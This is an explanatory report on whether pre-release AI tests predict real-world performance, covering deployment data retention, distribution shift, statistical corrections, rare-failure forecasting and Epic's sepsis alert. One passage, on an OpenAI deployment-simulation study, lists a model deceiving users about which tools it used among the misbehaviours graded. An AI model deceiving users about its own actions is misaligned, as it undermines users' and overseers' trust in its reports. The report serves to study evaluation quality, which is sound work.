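# When the developer cannot see deployment data, can pre-release evaluations be trusted?

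## What do developers see after release, and what stays hidden?

A pre-release evaluation is any test of an AI system done before the system is offered to users. The developer is the organisation that builds and first tests the system, and it is also called the vendor if it sells the system as a product. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, such as a hospital, a bank, an employer or an app maker. Buyers, regulators and the public treat a developer's test results as evidence of how the system will behave in use. The quality of that evidence depends largely on whether the tested cases resemble those that arise in use. A developer often cannot check this, because the cases that arise in use belong to its customers.

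Morgan Stanley, an American bank, used OpenAI's GPT-4 language model to build an internal chatbot that answers its financial advisers' questions from a library of 100,000 documents. *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, a favorable customer story from OpenAI, reports that more than 98% of adviser teams use it. OpenAI supplied the model under zero data retention, an agreement that the developer does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing. The bank did its own testing, in which advisers and prompt engineers graded the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence. The team later added translation tests, and it ran a fixed set of sample questions every day to look for weaknesses. Bank staff then took their findings to OpenAI and asked how to make the document search more accurate. OpenAI therefore learned how the chatbot performed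 in use at least partly from what the bank chose to tell it.

The developer's own tests look quite different from ordinary use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and brought it to banks a week later, with Morgan Stanley as one of two design partners (*Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*, 2026). One set of safety tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, consists of difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, ran Astra without its usual safeguards, and warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The hard requests in OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) come both from real use and from people trying to make the model misbehave. These tests can show that Astra handles hard requests better than its predecessor, but OpenAI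 did not design them to measure how often Astra fails in ordinary use, and they have little to do with a banker asking it to value a company.

The evaluation population is the people, cases or prompts in a test, and the served population is those the system meets in use. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. The mix of cases may differ. For example, bankers presumably ask more about bond prospectuses, and less about homework, than the general public does. The same prompt can also have different correct answers in the two populations. Whether an adviser may forward a summary to a client, for instance, depends on the bank's compliance rules. How much a shift matters depends on the claim that the test result has to support. A single success may be enough to show that a system can do something, but claims about how often it fails, which of two systems is better, or how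 it treats a particular group depend far more on how closely the evaluation population matches the served one.

### The routes by which a model reaches users

A developer usually sees most in its own consumer app. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide the supply chain into developers, hosts that run the model on servers, and application developers that build what the user sees. OpenAI is all three for ChatGPT, as Anthropic is for its Claude app. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps consumer chats until the user deletes them, then removes them from its back-end storage within 30 days. If the user agrees to let Anthropic use chats to improve its models, the company may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. It does not use incognito chats for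 model improvement, whatever the user's settings. So even in its own app, a developer may not be free to use every conversation to improve its models.

Both companies also sell versions of their apps to employers, and with these the developer holds the chats but is less free to use them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company stores an organisation's chats so that staff can return to them, and may anonymise the data for research or statistics if the contract permits it. In OpenAI's product for banks, the company does not train on a firm's business data by default. The firm's administrators set how long the workspace keeps data, and its compliance staff can export logs into their own audit systems. The bank is therefore better placed than OpenAI to study the model's mistakes.

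Much of a model's use comes through a programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send prompts to the model and get answers back, rather than through the developer's own apps. On its standard terms, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and the logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automated classifiers. It does not train on the data unless the customer opts in. The period varies with the feature: OpenAI keeps nothing from audio transcription, but it keeps conversations that a customer stores through the API until they are deleted. Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, except for conversations that its classifiers flag as violating its usage policy (up to two years) and feedback that customers submit (five years). Thirty days is a short time for studying errors. If a client disputes a piece of advice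 in the third month, the developer will normally have deleted its copy of the exchange. The developer also sees only the text sent through the API, which may not show who asked or what the application did with the reply.

Zero data retention removes even this temporary log, with some exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that staff cannot review customer content and that the company keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed a request. Automated systems still check each exchange as it passes and send OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity when they detect a risk. One exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires providers to report. Another is features of the interface, such as batch processing, that are not eligible and may store content. The signals concern misuse, so a summary that gets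 a bond's maturity date wrong would raise no alert, and OpenAI would have no record of it.

Anthropic has narrowed this option for its strongest models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required since June 9, 2026 that prompts and outputs of these models be kept for 30 days on every platform, because some attacks only become visible across many requests. Its *Covered Models* adds Claude Fable 5.2, which the company designated in November 2026, to the list and temporarily lets eligible customers return to zero retention. OpenAI has objected that such requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations.

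Many companies use a model through a third-party cloud, and the cloud company may then hold the records instead of the developer. AWS's *Data retention* requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or its successors on Bedrock, Amazon's service of this kind, to let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and allow its staff to review them. Anthropic makes this review a condition of access but does not receive the content. AWS no longer acts on an older setting that let customers share their data with the model's developer, so customers who are willing to share cannot do so that way. Microsoft similarly undertakes not to make prompts and completions available to OpenAI when it hosts OpenAI's models itself. Microsoft does the abuse monitoring, and its own authorised employees review flagged material. OpenAI may therefore hold a month of logs for a customer who buys directly, but none for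 one who buys the same model from Microsoft.

However, the data a developer could have seen depends on which service the deployer bought, not just on which cloud provider it used. Amazon's customers can also reach Claude through a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself under the same controls as on its direct interface.

A developer can lose all sight of how its model is used once the model is installed on a classified system. In April 2026 Anthropic told a US federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon has deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk on the ground that it interfered in how the military may use its technology, and interfering would be hard without access.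 Anthropic added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, which leaves the checking to the Pentagon. OpenAI apparently sees much more of the military's use, since it says its models run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems in place and with security-cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop". A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines can be as closed to the developer as the Pentagon is to Anthropic, unless the contract requires it to report back.

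Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Stein and colleagues point out that when a cloud company hosts an open-weight model, or an application developer runs one on rented servers, a host still receives and processes the data. But application developers and private individuals can also run the model on their own hardware. The hosts are then small and scattered, so collecting information from them at scale would be difficult. The model's developer has no contract with most of them and may not know who they are.

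### Four obstacles

Conversations may not reach a developer's evaluators for four reasons: nobody collected the data, someone deleted it, another organisation holds it, or the developer holds it without the right to read or reuse it. The table shows the usual situation for each route.

| Route | Who holds the conversations | Main obstacle for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's consumer app | Developer, until the user deletes them | Some users withhold permission for reuse |
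| Developer's workplace product | Developer, under the customer's settings | Contract limits on reuse |
| API on standard terms | Developer, for about 30 days | Deletion, and limits on reuse |
| API with zero data retention | The customer, if anyone | Deletion after processing |
| Third-party cloud | Often the cloud company, sometimes nobody | Another organisation holds the data |
| Classified or on-premise installation | The deployer, if anyone | The data does not reach the developer |
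| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model, if anyone | Nobody collects the data centrally |

How the developer can still get evidence depends on why it can't see the data. If nobody recorded the conversations, no later agreement can recover them, and evidence has to come from new tests, most naturally on the deployer's own cases. If the conversations are deleted, the developer could still count errors as they occur and keep only the counts. If a cloud company or a bank holds the data, the developer could in principle still learn from it, provided that the holder is willing to run the analysis or share the result.

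Outsiders have the most trouble recognising when a developer holds data that it cannot read. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention after giving the customer written notice. Under one of the resulting arrangements, Private Retention, it stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes that content from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Anthropic's 30-day rule is similar. By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the retained conversations, and a small group of approved reviewers gets access only through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged something. A company can therefore truthfully say that it retains the data even if none of its staff has read an ordinary conversation. Reviewers who see mainly flagged conversations learn about suspected abuse but don't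 get a representative sample of the model's everyday mistakes.

### Missing outcomes

Even a developer that could read every log would mostly not learn what happened next, which is what a hospital or bank cares about. A log may contain an adviser's question and the model's summary, but whether the advice was sound may depend on what the client did with it and how the investment turned out. Likewise, a transcript of a medical conversation does not record whether the patient fell ill. Stein and colleagues accordingly separate information about how an application is used from information about its impacts and incidents, and argue that governments should ensure that someone links the two. Information about impacts and incidents comes from incident reports, surveys of affected people and social or economic statistics, none of which a model developer ordinarily collects.

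Even ambitious recent studies of real use examine only the text of conversations. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a language model grade conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, labelling only the final reply in each. This is enough to catch failures that show in the text or in the model's reasoning, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it used, but it would not catch a confident, well-written answer that turned out to be wrong. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude conversations through automated summaries. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic advises reading the summaries as interpretations of the conversations, not as an objective measure of their content. The summaries are even further removed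 than the conversations from what happened to the user afterwards.

### How the visible part of use differs from the whole

The same two projects leave out a lot of use before any analysis begins. Williams and colleagues drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and their forecasts of failure rates generally came within a factor of two to five of the rates they later observed. For these forecasts, they used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, all API traffic and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with a file attached. They say their figures are most representative of this filtered set of conversations.

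For its pilot, Anthropic drew three samples of about 250,000 conversations each, all from Free, Pro and Max users in April and May 2026. The samples excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. For Claude Code, the company's programming tool, it used data only from people who had opted in to model improvement.

The data developers can see is not a random sample of use. Users who withhold permission may do so because their conversations are sensitive, and companies buy enterprise terms because they handle confidential material. Collecting more of the same data does not correct for what is missing. Suppose a developer can see 60% of its traffic and finds one failure in every 10,000 replies there, while the hidden 40% has five in every 10,000. The overall rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 per 10,000, but a visible sample ten times as large would still give an estimate of about 1.

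The direction of the error is also unknown. Business use may be less risky than consumer use, with fewer attempts to provoke the model, or riskier, with longer documents and more serious mistakes. A bank's use is typical of what the OpenAI study excluded, because it runs through enterprise accounts or the API and much of the work starts from a file.

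## When does a test result hold for people who were not tested?

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 prompts. It fails on 9 of the 900 casual prompts and on 10 of the 100 professional ones, which come from bankers and lawyers. The developer might use these results to support four claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the chatbot can make this kind of mistake, that it does so 1.9% of the time, that it does so less often than another chatbot, or that it is reliable enough for bankers.

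### Which claims need a representative sample

The claim about what the chatbot can do doesn't need a representative sample, because one genuine instance proves it, however odd the prompt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of such a finding by how often the test procedure wrongly reports a behaviour. If that happens 1% of the time, a reproduced finding is about 100 times more likely when the model has the capability than when it lacks it.

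A test that fails to elicit a capability is much weaker evidence than one that succeeds. A chatbot that answers 10,000 cookery questions without writing any malicious code may still be able to write it, and another 10,000 cookery questions would not help rule that out. Failed attempts count as evidence only if the same attempts would probably have succeeded on a model that has the capability. Kaur gives the example of a campaign of attacks that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If a dangerous model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one half as often, a model would have to get through a fixed list of roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. To learn the 90% figure, a developer has to try the campaign on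 a model known to have the capability, and almost no laboratory publishes the result. Developers apply the same reasoning in worst-case testing of open-weight models, where they retrain a model to misbehave before testing it.

A claim about a failure rate needs a representative sample, or a reliable way to correct an unrepresentative one. A model might fail only on a kind of prompt that is very rare in the test but makes up nearly all of its use. Kaur points out that even a test with no failures would then put no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. This gap makes a failure rate on the test sets a poor estimate for ordinary users, though it does not show that the sets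 misrepresent attacks, which they are meant to imitate.

Even when a change in inputs makes test scores inaccurate, comparisons between models often still hold. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) cites experiments in which image-recognition models did noticeably worse on newly collected pictures than on existing benchmarks but kept largely the same order. But the order can change. Suppose one chatbot fails on 1.9% of the prompts in the developer's test but on 10% of the professional prompts, while a second fails on 3% of both professional and other prompts. The first does better on the test, but a bank should prefer the second because it fails less often on professional prompts.

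Comparing two models also takes more data than testing one. By Kaur's calculations, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, but a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%.

To support a claim about a group, a test has to include enough members of that group, and the developer has to report their results separately. The overall failure rate of 1.9% does not show the 10% rate on professional prompts. The group's share of the test can differ from its share of actual use. A test with half its prompts from bankers would measure their failure rate better than one with a tenth. But the bankers in the test have to resemble the bankers who will use the system. Even 100 prompts give only a rough estimate, since ten failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere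 from about 5% to 18%.

### What can differ between the test and use

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers were using the same names for different kinds of shift, and proposed standard definitions. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. In a prior probability shift, the base rate changes, as when a disease is rarer among a new hospital's patients but causes the same symptoms. In a concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, as with compliance rules that differ between banks.

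They associate covariate shift with problems such as fraud detection, where a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and prior probability shift with problems such as diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms. The mix and the relation can also change at the same time. In 2012 they considered such cases impossible to solve.

Shift often occurs because some people are easier to sample than others. University researchers can easily survey students but may leave out prisoners. A lender never learns whether applicants rejected by an earlier model would have repaid their loans. Chatbot users who withhold their data are missing from the developer's sample in much the same way.

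The relation between an input and its correct answer changes more often when the input leaves out relevant information. People label a photograph of a dog the same way almost everywhere, so shifts in image recognition mostly concern the mix of inputs. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the relation are common in tables of data because the tables leave out variables that matter. Prompts can also leave out relevant information. For example, an adviser's question may not name the bank whose rules decide the answer.

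### Correcting for a different mix

If only the mix changes, the developer can correct for it. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the failure rates that the test found for each kind of use, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares of those kinds in the served population. The failure rate in use is then

r = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …

A chatbot that fails in 1% of casual uses and 10% of professional uses has an overall failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% when 90% of its use is casual and 10% is professional, as in the test. For a customer whose use is 30% casual and 70% professional, the rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%, so this customer will see the same chatbot fail nearly four times as often.

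The developer can make the same correction case by case, weighting each test case by its kind's share in use divided by its kind's share in the test. Professional prompts get a weight of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 and casual ones 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3, so the 10 professional failures count as 70 and the 9 casual failures as 3, for a total of 73 in 1,000. When inputs have many features instead of two kinds, statisticians estimate this ratio from data and call the method importance weighting. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) applies it to language-model scores. The paper also includes a way to estimate the gap between two models for each kind of prompt, which would reveal a reversal like the one between the two chatbots above.

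For the simple version, the developer needs only the shares from the customer, which a bank could supply without disclosing any prompts. But the corrected figure is less certain than the original 1.9% because it depends mostly on the 100 professional prompts. Its margin of error is about 4 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for the original.

A test result holds for people who were not tested only if the test included every kind of use found among them and the failure rate within each kind is the same in use as it was in the test. The second condition is easy to violate without noticing. If the professional prompts in the test were short questions and the bank's staff upload 80-page prospectuses, the 10% failure rate may not apply to the staff, even though both count as professional use.

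Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, show this happening with a real model. They took competition mathematics problems that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, had probably seen in training, and made two sets of altered versions. One set changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the underlying logic. They then estimated GPT-4.1's performance on the altered problems from its performance on the originals, using weights combined with a model that predicted its errors. The estimates were too optimistic for both sets, and more so where the logic had changed. The weights depended on a numerical summary of each problem's text. Most of the older language models used to make these summaries produced almost the same summaries for the original problems and those with altered logic, so weights based on them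 corrected little.

How many kinds of use a test has to cover depends on the product. Talwar cites a finding that more than 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fall into 66 tasks, and gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot, which has to answer questions such as the price of a monthly pass. When a limited number of questions makes up most of the use, a test can include them. It then doesn't matter if the model saw those questions in training, because users will ask exactly the same ones. Talwar proves that, without fresh test cases or further access to the model, accurate evaluation is possible only when use is concentrated in this way.

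Test results for open-ended assistants are harder to generalize to other people, because what people ask depends partly on the model's last reply and on how the interface looks. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) therefore argues that a developer needs to say which users and interactions its test represents, and why those are appropriate for the intended use. It considers developers more likely to have a defensible answer when the workflow is narrow and fixed. By that standard, a test of a bank's document search would be easier to defend than a test of a general chatbot.

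### When nobody tested part of the use

Weighting the test cases cannot provide evidence about kinds of cases missing from the test, as *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) notes for clinical prediction models. The developer can still calculate bounds on the overall failure rate. Suppose that a share p of use is of kinds that nobody tested, and that the failure rate on the rest is r. The overall failure rate then lies between (1 − p)r, if the system never fails on the untested part, and (1 − p)r + p, if it always does. With r = 1.9% and p = 20%, that is between 1.5% and 21.5%.

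The width of this range is p, so a larger test of the same kinds of use would not narrow it. The range is nearly useless for rare failures. If a developer finds one failure in 10,000 replies but cannot see 40% of its traffic, the upper limit on the failure rate is just over 40%.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the untested use. For instance, if the untested use fails at most ten times as often as the tested use, the upper limit in the first example falls from 21.5% to 0.8 × 1.9% + 0.2 × 19% = 5.3%. Nothing in the test data supports the factor of ten, so the developer should state it and give a reason for it.

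Lin and colleagues take a similar approach to the information lost in their text summaries. They assume the missing information has a certain influence and compute the worst performance compatible with that assumption. To gauge how large the influence could be, they suggest removing some known information and measuring its importance. In their mathematics experiment, the worst-case figure fell to the true performance once they assumed a large enough influence.

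### Changes in the base rate

A change in the base rate can matter a great deal for systems that raise alerts, even if the system works as well as before. Suppose an alert detects 80% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and is not triggered for 90% of those who do not have it (its specificity). The table shows the results among 1,000 patients at two hospitals.

| | Disease in 20% of patients | Disease in 2% of patients |
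|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 14% |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it largely determines whether doctors find the alerts worth reading. It falls from 67% to 14% at the second hospital because many more healthy patients there can trigger false alerts.

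Vendors often report a different measure, the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC does not depend on how many patients have the disease, so it would be the same at both hospitals. A vendor could therefore report an accurate AUC to a hospital where six out of seven alerts are false. This problem has occurred with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

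A hospital that knows its own base rate can redo the calculation before it buys the system. The result will be right only if the system's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as in the test. If the hospital sees patients at an earlier stage of the disease, for example, the system may detect fewer of them.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

A deployer may have plenty of inputs but no correct answers to check the model's outputs against, because experts are expensive or the outcome takes years to appear. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy from the inputs and outputs alone.

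Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabeled data can work for every kind of shift. Even someone who knew everything about the evaluation population and every input in the served population could not work out an arbitrary model's accuracy in use without assuming something about how inputs relate to right answers there.

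For example, the hospital alert goes off for 24% of patients at the first hospital and 11.4% at the second. The disease may be rarer at the second hospital, in which case 14% of the alerts there are correct. Or fewer patients there may have the symptoms that set off the alert, while each alert is as likely to be correct as at the first hospital, which is 67%. The number of alerts is the same under both explanations, so counting more of them would not help. Patients' detailed records might make one explanation more plausible, but *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that data without right answers cannot in general distinguish a base-rate shift from a covariate shift.

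Learning the right answers for a few cases can show which explanation is correct. If doctors at the second hospital checked 20 flagged patients, they would expect to find about 3 with the disease under one explanation and about 13 under the other. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls such a sample a target audit and contrasts it with methods that use an unlimited supply of unlabelled cases.

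#### Model confidence

The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy without the right answers is to use the confidence that many models report with each answer. If a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Developers can adjust a model until its confidence matches its accuracy on their own test data, but the match seldom holds on new data. Garg and colleagues found that even after such an adjustment, average confidence differed from true accuracy by about 13 percentage points on a set of land-use images.

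They proposed a threshold instead. If the model is right on 90% of the labelled test cases, the tester finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. The model's estimated accuracy on the new population is the share of that population's cases that exceed the same level. This method cut the error of the estimate to less than 3 points on the land-use images, and to about 1 point on new versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures. It worked much less well when the new data contained types of object missing from the training data, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog within the class of dogs. In one such dataset the error was about 18 points, which is discouraging for a developer whose customers differ from the people it tested.

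Later work still needs an assumption. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that both average confidence and the threshold method require the relation between input and correct answer to stay the same. A change in a radar's surroundings can alter that relation, and detectors tend to become overconfident.

In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) designed a method for cases where one organisation builds a model and another has the data. The model's provider uses its own labelled cases to learn how the model's confidence and similar signals relate to correct answers. The customer supplies unlabelled cases, and a statistical test checks whether the model's estimated accuracy on them is lower than on the provider's test by more than an agreed margin. The result is "suitable" or "inconclusive",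 so a lack of evidence never counts as approval. On the land-use images, the method detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3%. But Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make the estimates reliable for the customer's data without assumptions about how it differs from the provider's. Since the method needs only the model's outputs, a bank could in principle run it on its own machines and send back only the result.

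*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports that systems trained to predict when a language model will be right mostly learn which sorts of question were easy in the training set, and that this knowledge does not transfer to new questions. Signals from the model's own generation process, such as the probability it assigned to the words it produced, need no such training, so they are easier to use in a new deployment. Using them still requires some evidence that, in that deployment, the model is right more often when it is more confident.

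#### Agreement between models

Other methods compare the answers of several models. If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement helps estimate their rate of error. But models can also agree on the same wrong answer, and the comparison misses those errors. Garg and colleagues found that on a set of Amazon reviews, the estimate from two models' disagreement was about 18 points away from the true accuracy, while the threshold method's estimate was less than 2 points away.

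*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) uses agreement among many models to estimate a model's accuracy on new data. On many datasets, plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on the original test data gives roughly a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that in those cases the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree fall on the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require the right answers, so a tester can draw the line from agreement alone and use it to convert a model's accuracy on the original data into an estimate for the new data.

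They do not claim that the pattern is universal, and later work has found exceptions. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) names two datasets on which accuracies do not fall on a line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a more worrying failure. If models rely on a misleading cue, such as the background of a picture, the method systematically overestimates their accuracy on cases without it.

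Another option is to calculate an upper limit on the error instead of an exact estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, search for a rival model that mostly agrees with the deployed one on the old data but disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. The limit is the deployed model's error on the old data, plus the increase in disagreement and a correction for sample size. It holds if the deployed model's answers differ from the right answers no more than they differ from the rival's. But the search may stop before it finds the rival that disagrees most on the new data. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that the limit then looks reassuringly low while the true error may be above it.

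These methods may be more useful for choosing between models. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without using the correct answers for the X-rays there. In the best case, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, meaning only two adjacent models were swapped. A hospital could use such a ranking to decide which model to try first, but not to tell whether even the best one was good enough.

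### Failures too rare to appear in the test

If a system's true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when r is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So a system that did not fail in 100,000 trials may still fail up to about 3 times per 100,000, at 95% confidence. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be up to about 3,000 failures a day.

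Safety tests are often far smaller. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that passes all of them may still fail on about one prompt in 174. Kaur still thinks such tests have some value. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the model would pass them all 59% of the time, so a clean result would show very little.

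The rule of three also requires that the trials be drawn independently from the population the model will serve. Test writers often produce many variations of one template, and a model that passes one variation will probably pass the others. If each template has 25 variations and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, then by a standard approximation 100,000 prompts provide about as much information as 29,000 independent ones. The upper limit then rises to roughly 10 failures per 100,000.

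A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that it refuses 99 times may lead to a harmful answer on the hundredth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability that each prompt will lead to a harmful answer, called the elicitation probability, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. This probability can be above zero even if the test never produces a harmful answer.

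The forecast uses only the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The method converts each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to the ten scores and extends it to the number of prompts expected in use, to estimate how dangerous the worst of those prompts will be.

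To check the method, the researchers had a language model write requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They then used a sample of 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

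Many tiny risks can add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk and found that it can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous.

The researchers checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. To forecast from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million conversations, a developer would have to extrapolate a hundred times further. The researchers also assumed that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts in use. They suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, but recognise that attackers change their prompts in response to the model and that people find new uses for better models. A developer that cannot see its business customers' past prompts has no such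 data to build a test for them.

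## How did medical AI perform on patients its vendors had not chosen?

Sepsis alerts provide unusually good evidence on this question because researchers at many hospitals have tested one vendor's model on their own patients. The vendor, Epic Systems, is an American company that sells hospital patient-record software and held about 41% of the inpatient market in 2025. Epic trains its prediction models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers them to health systems generally, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

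Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic built it as a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from the patient's record, and fitted it to pooled data from three unnamed health care organisations. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. The model did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Hospitals therefore had little evidence about the model beyond Epic's own figures.

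### The first version at Michigan

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, in which 2,552 patients developed sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, it raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, since the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

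Differences between patients may not explain the whole drop, because the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US public health agency. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. Epic objected to the change of definition. It also complained to Pew that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients and had overlooked two published studies.

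Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the design of the test can matter. They studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, keeping the model, the patients and the definition of sepsis fixed and varying only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis patients flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
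|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors acted before the patient formally met the criteria, ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood of very ill patients. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could raise the patient's score and trigger an alert about something she already suspected. The AUC may also have fallen partly because the record contains less information early in a stay. But hospitals buy the alert for those early hours, when the model did no better than guessing.

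### Why the same model did better in some hospitals

In a later study of nine hospitals, the model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to results for each hospital that Patel and colleagues obtained from the study's researchers. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In the two hospitals with the lowest AUCs, sepsis occurred in about 12% of cases, compared with 4% to 8% in the other seven.

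The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so the more likely explanation is that hospitals with more sepsis also have sicker patients among those without sepsis. It is easy to rank a patient with sepsis above one with a sprained ankle, and much harder if the patient without sepsis has cancer and a fever.

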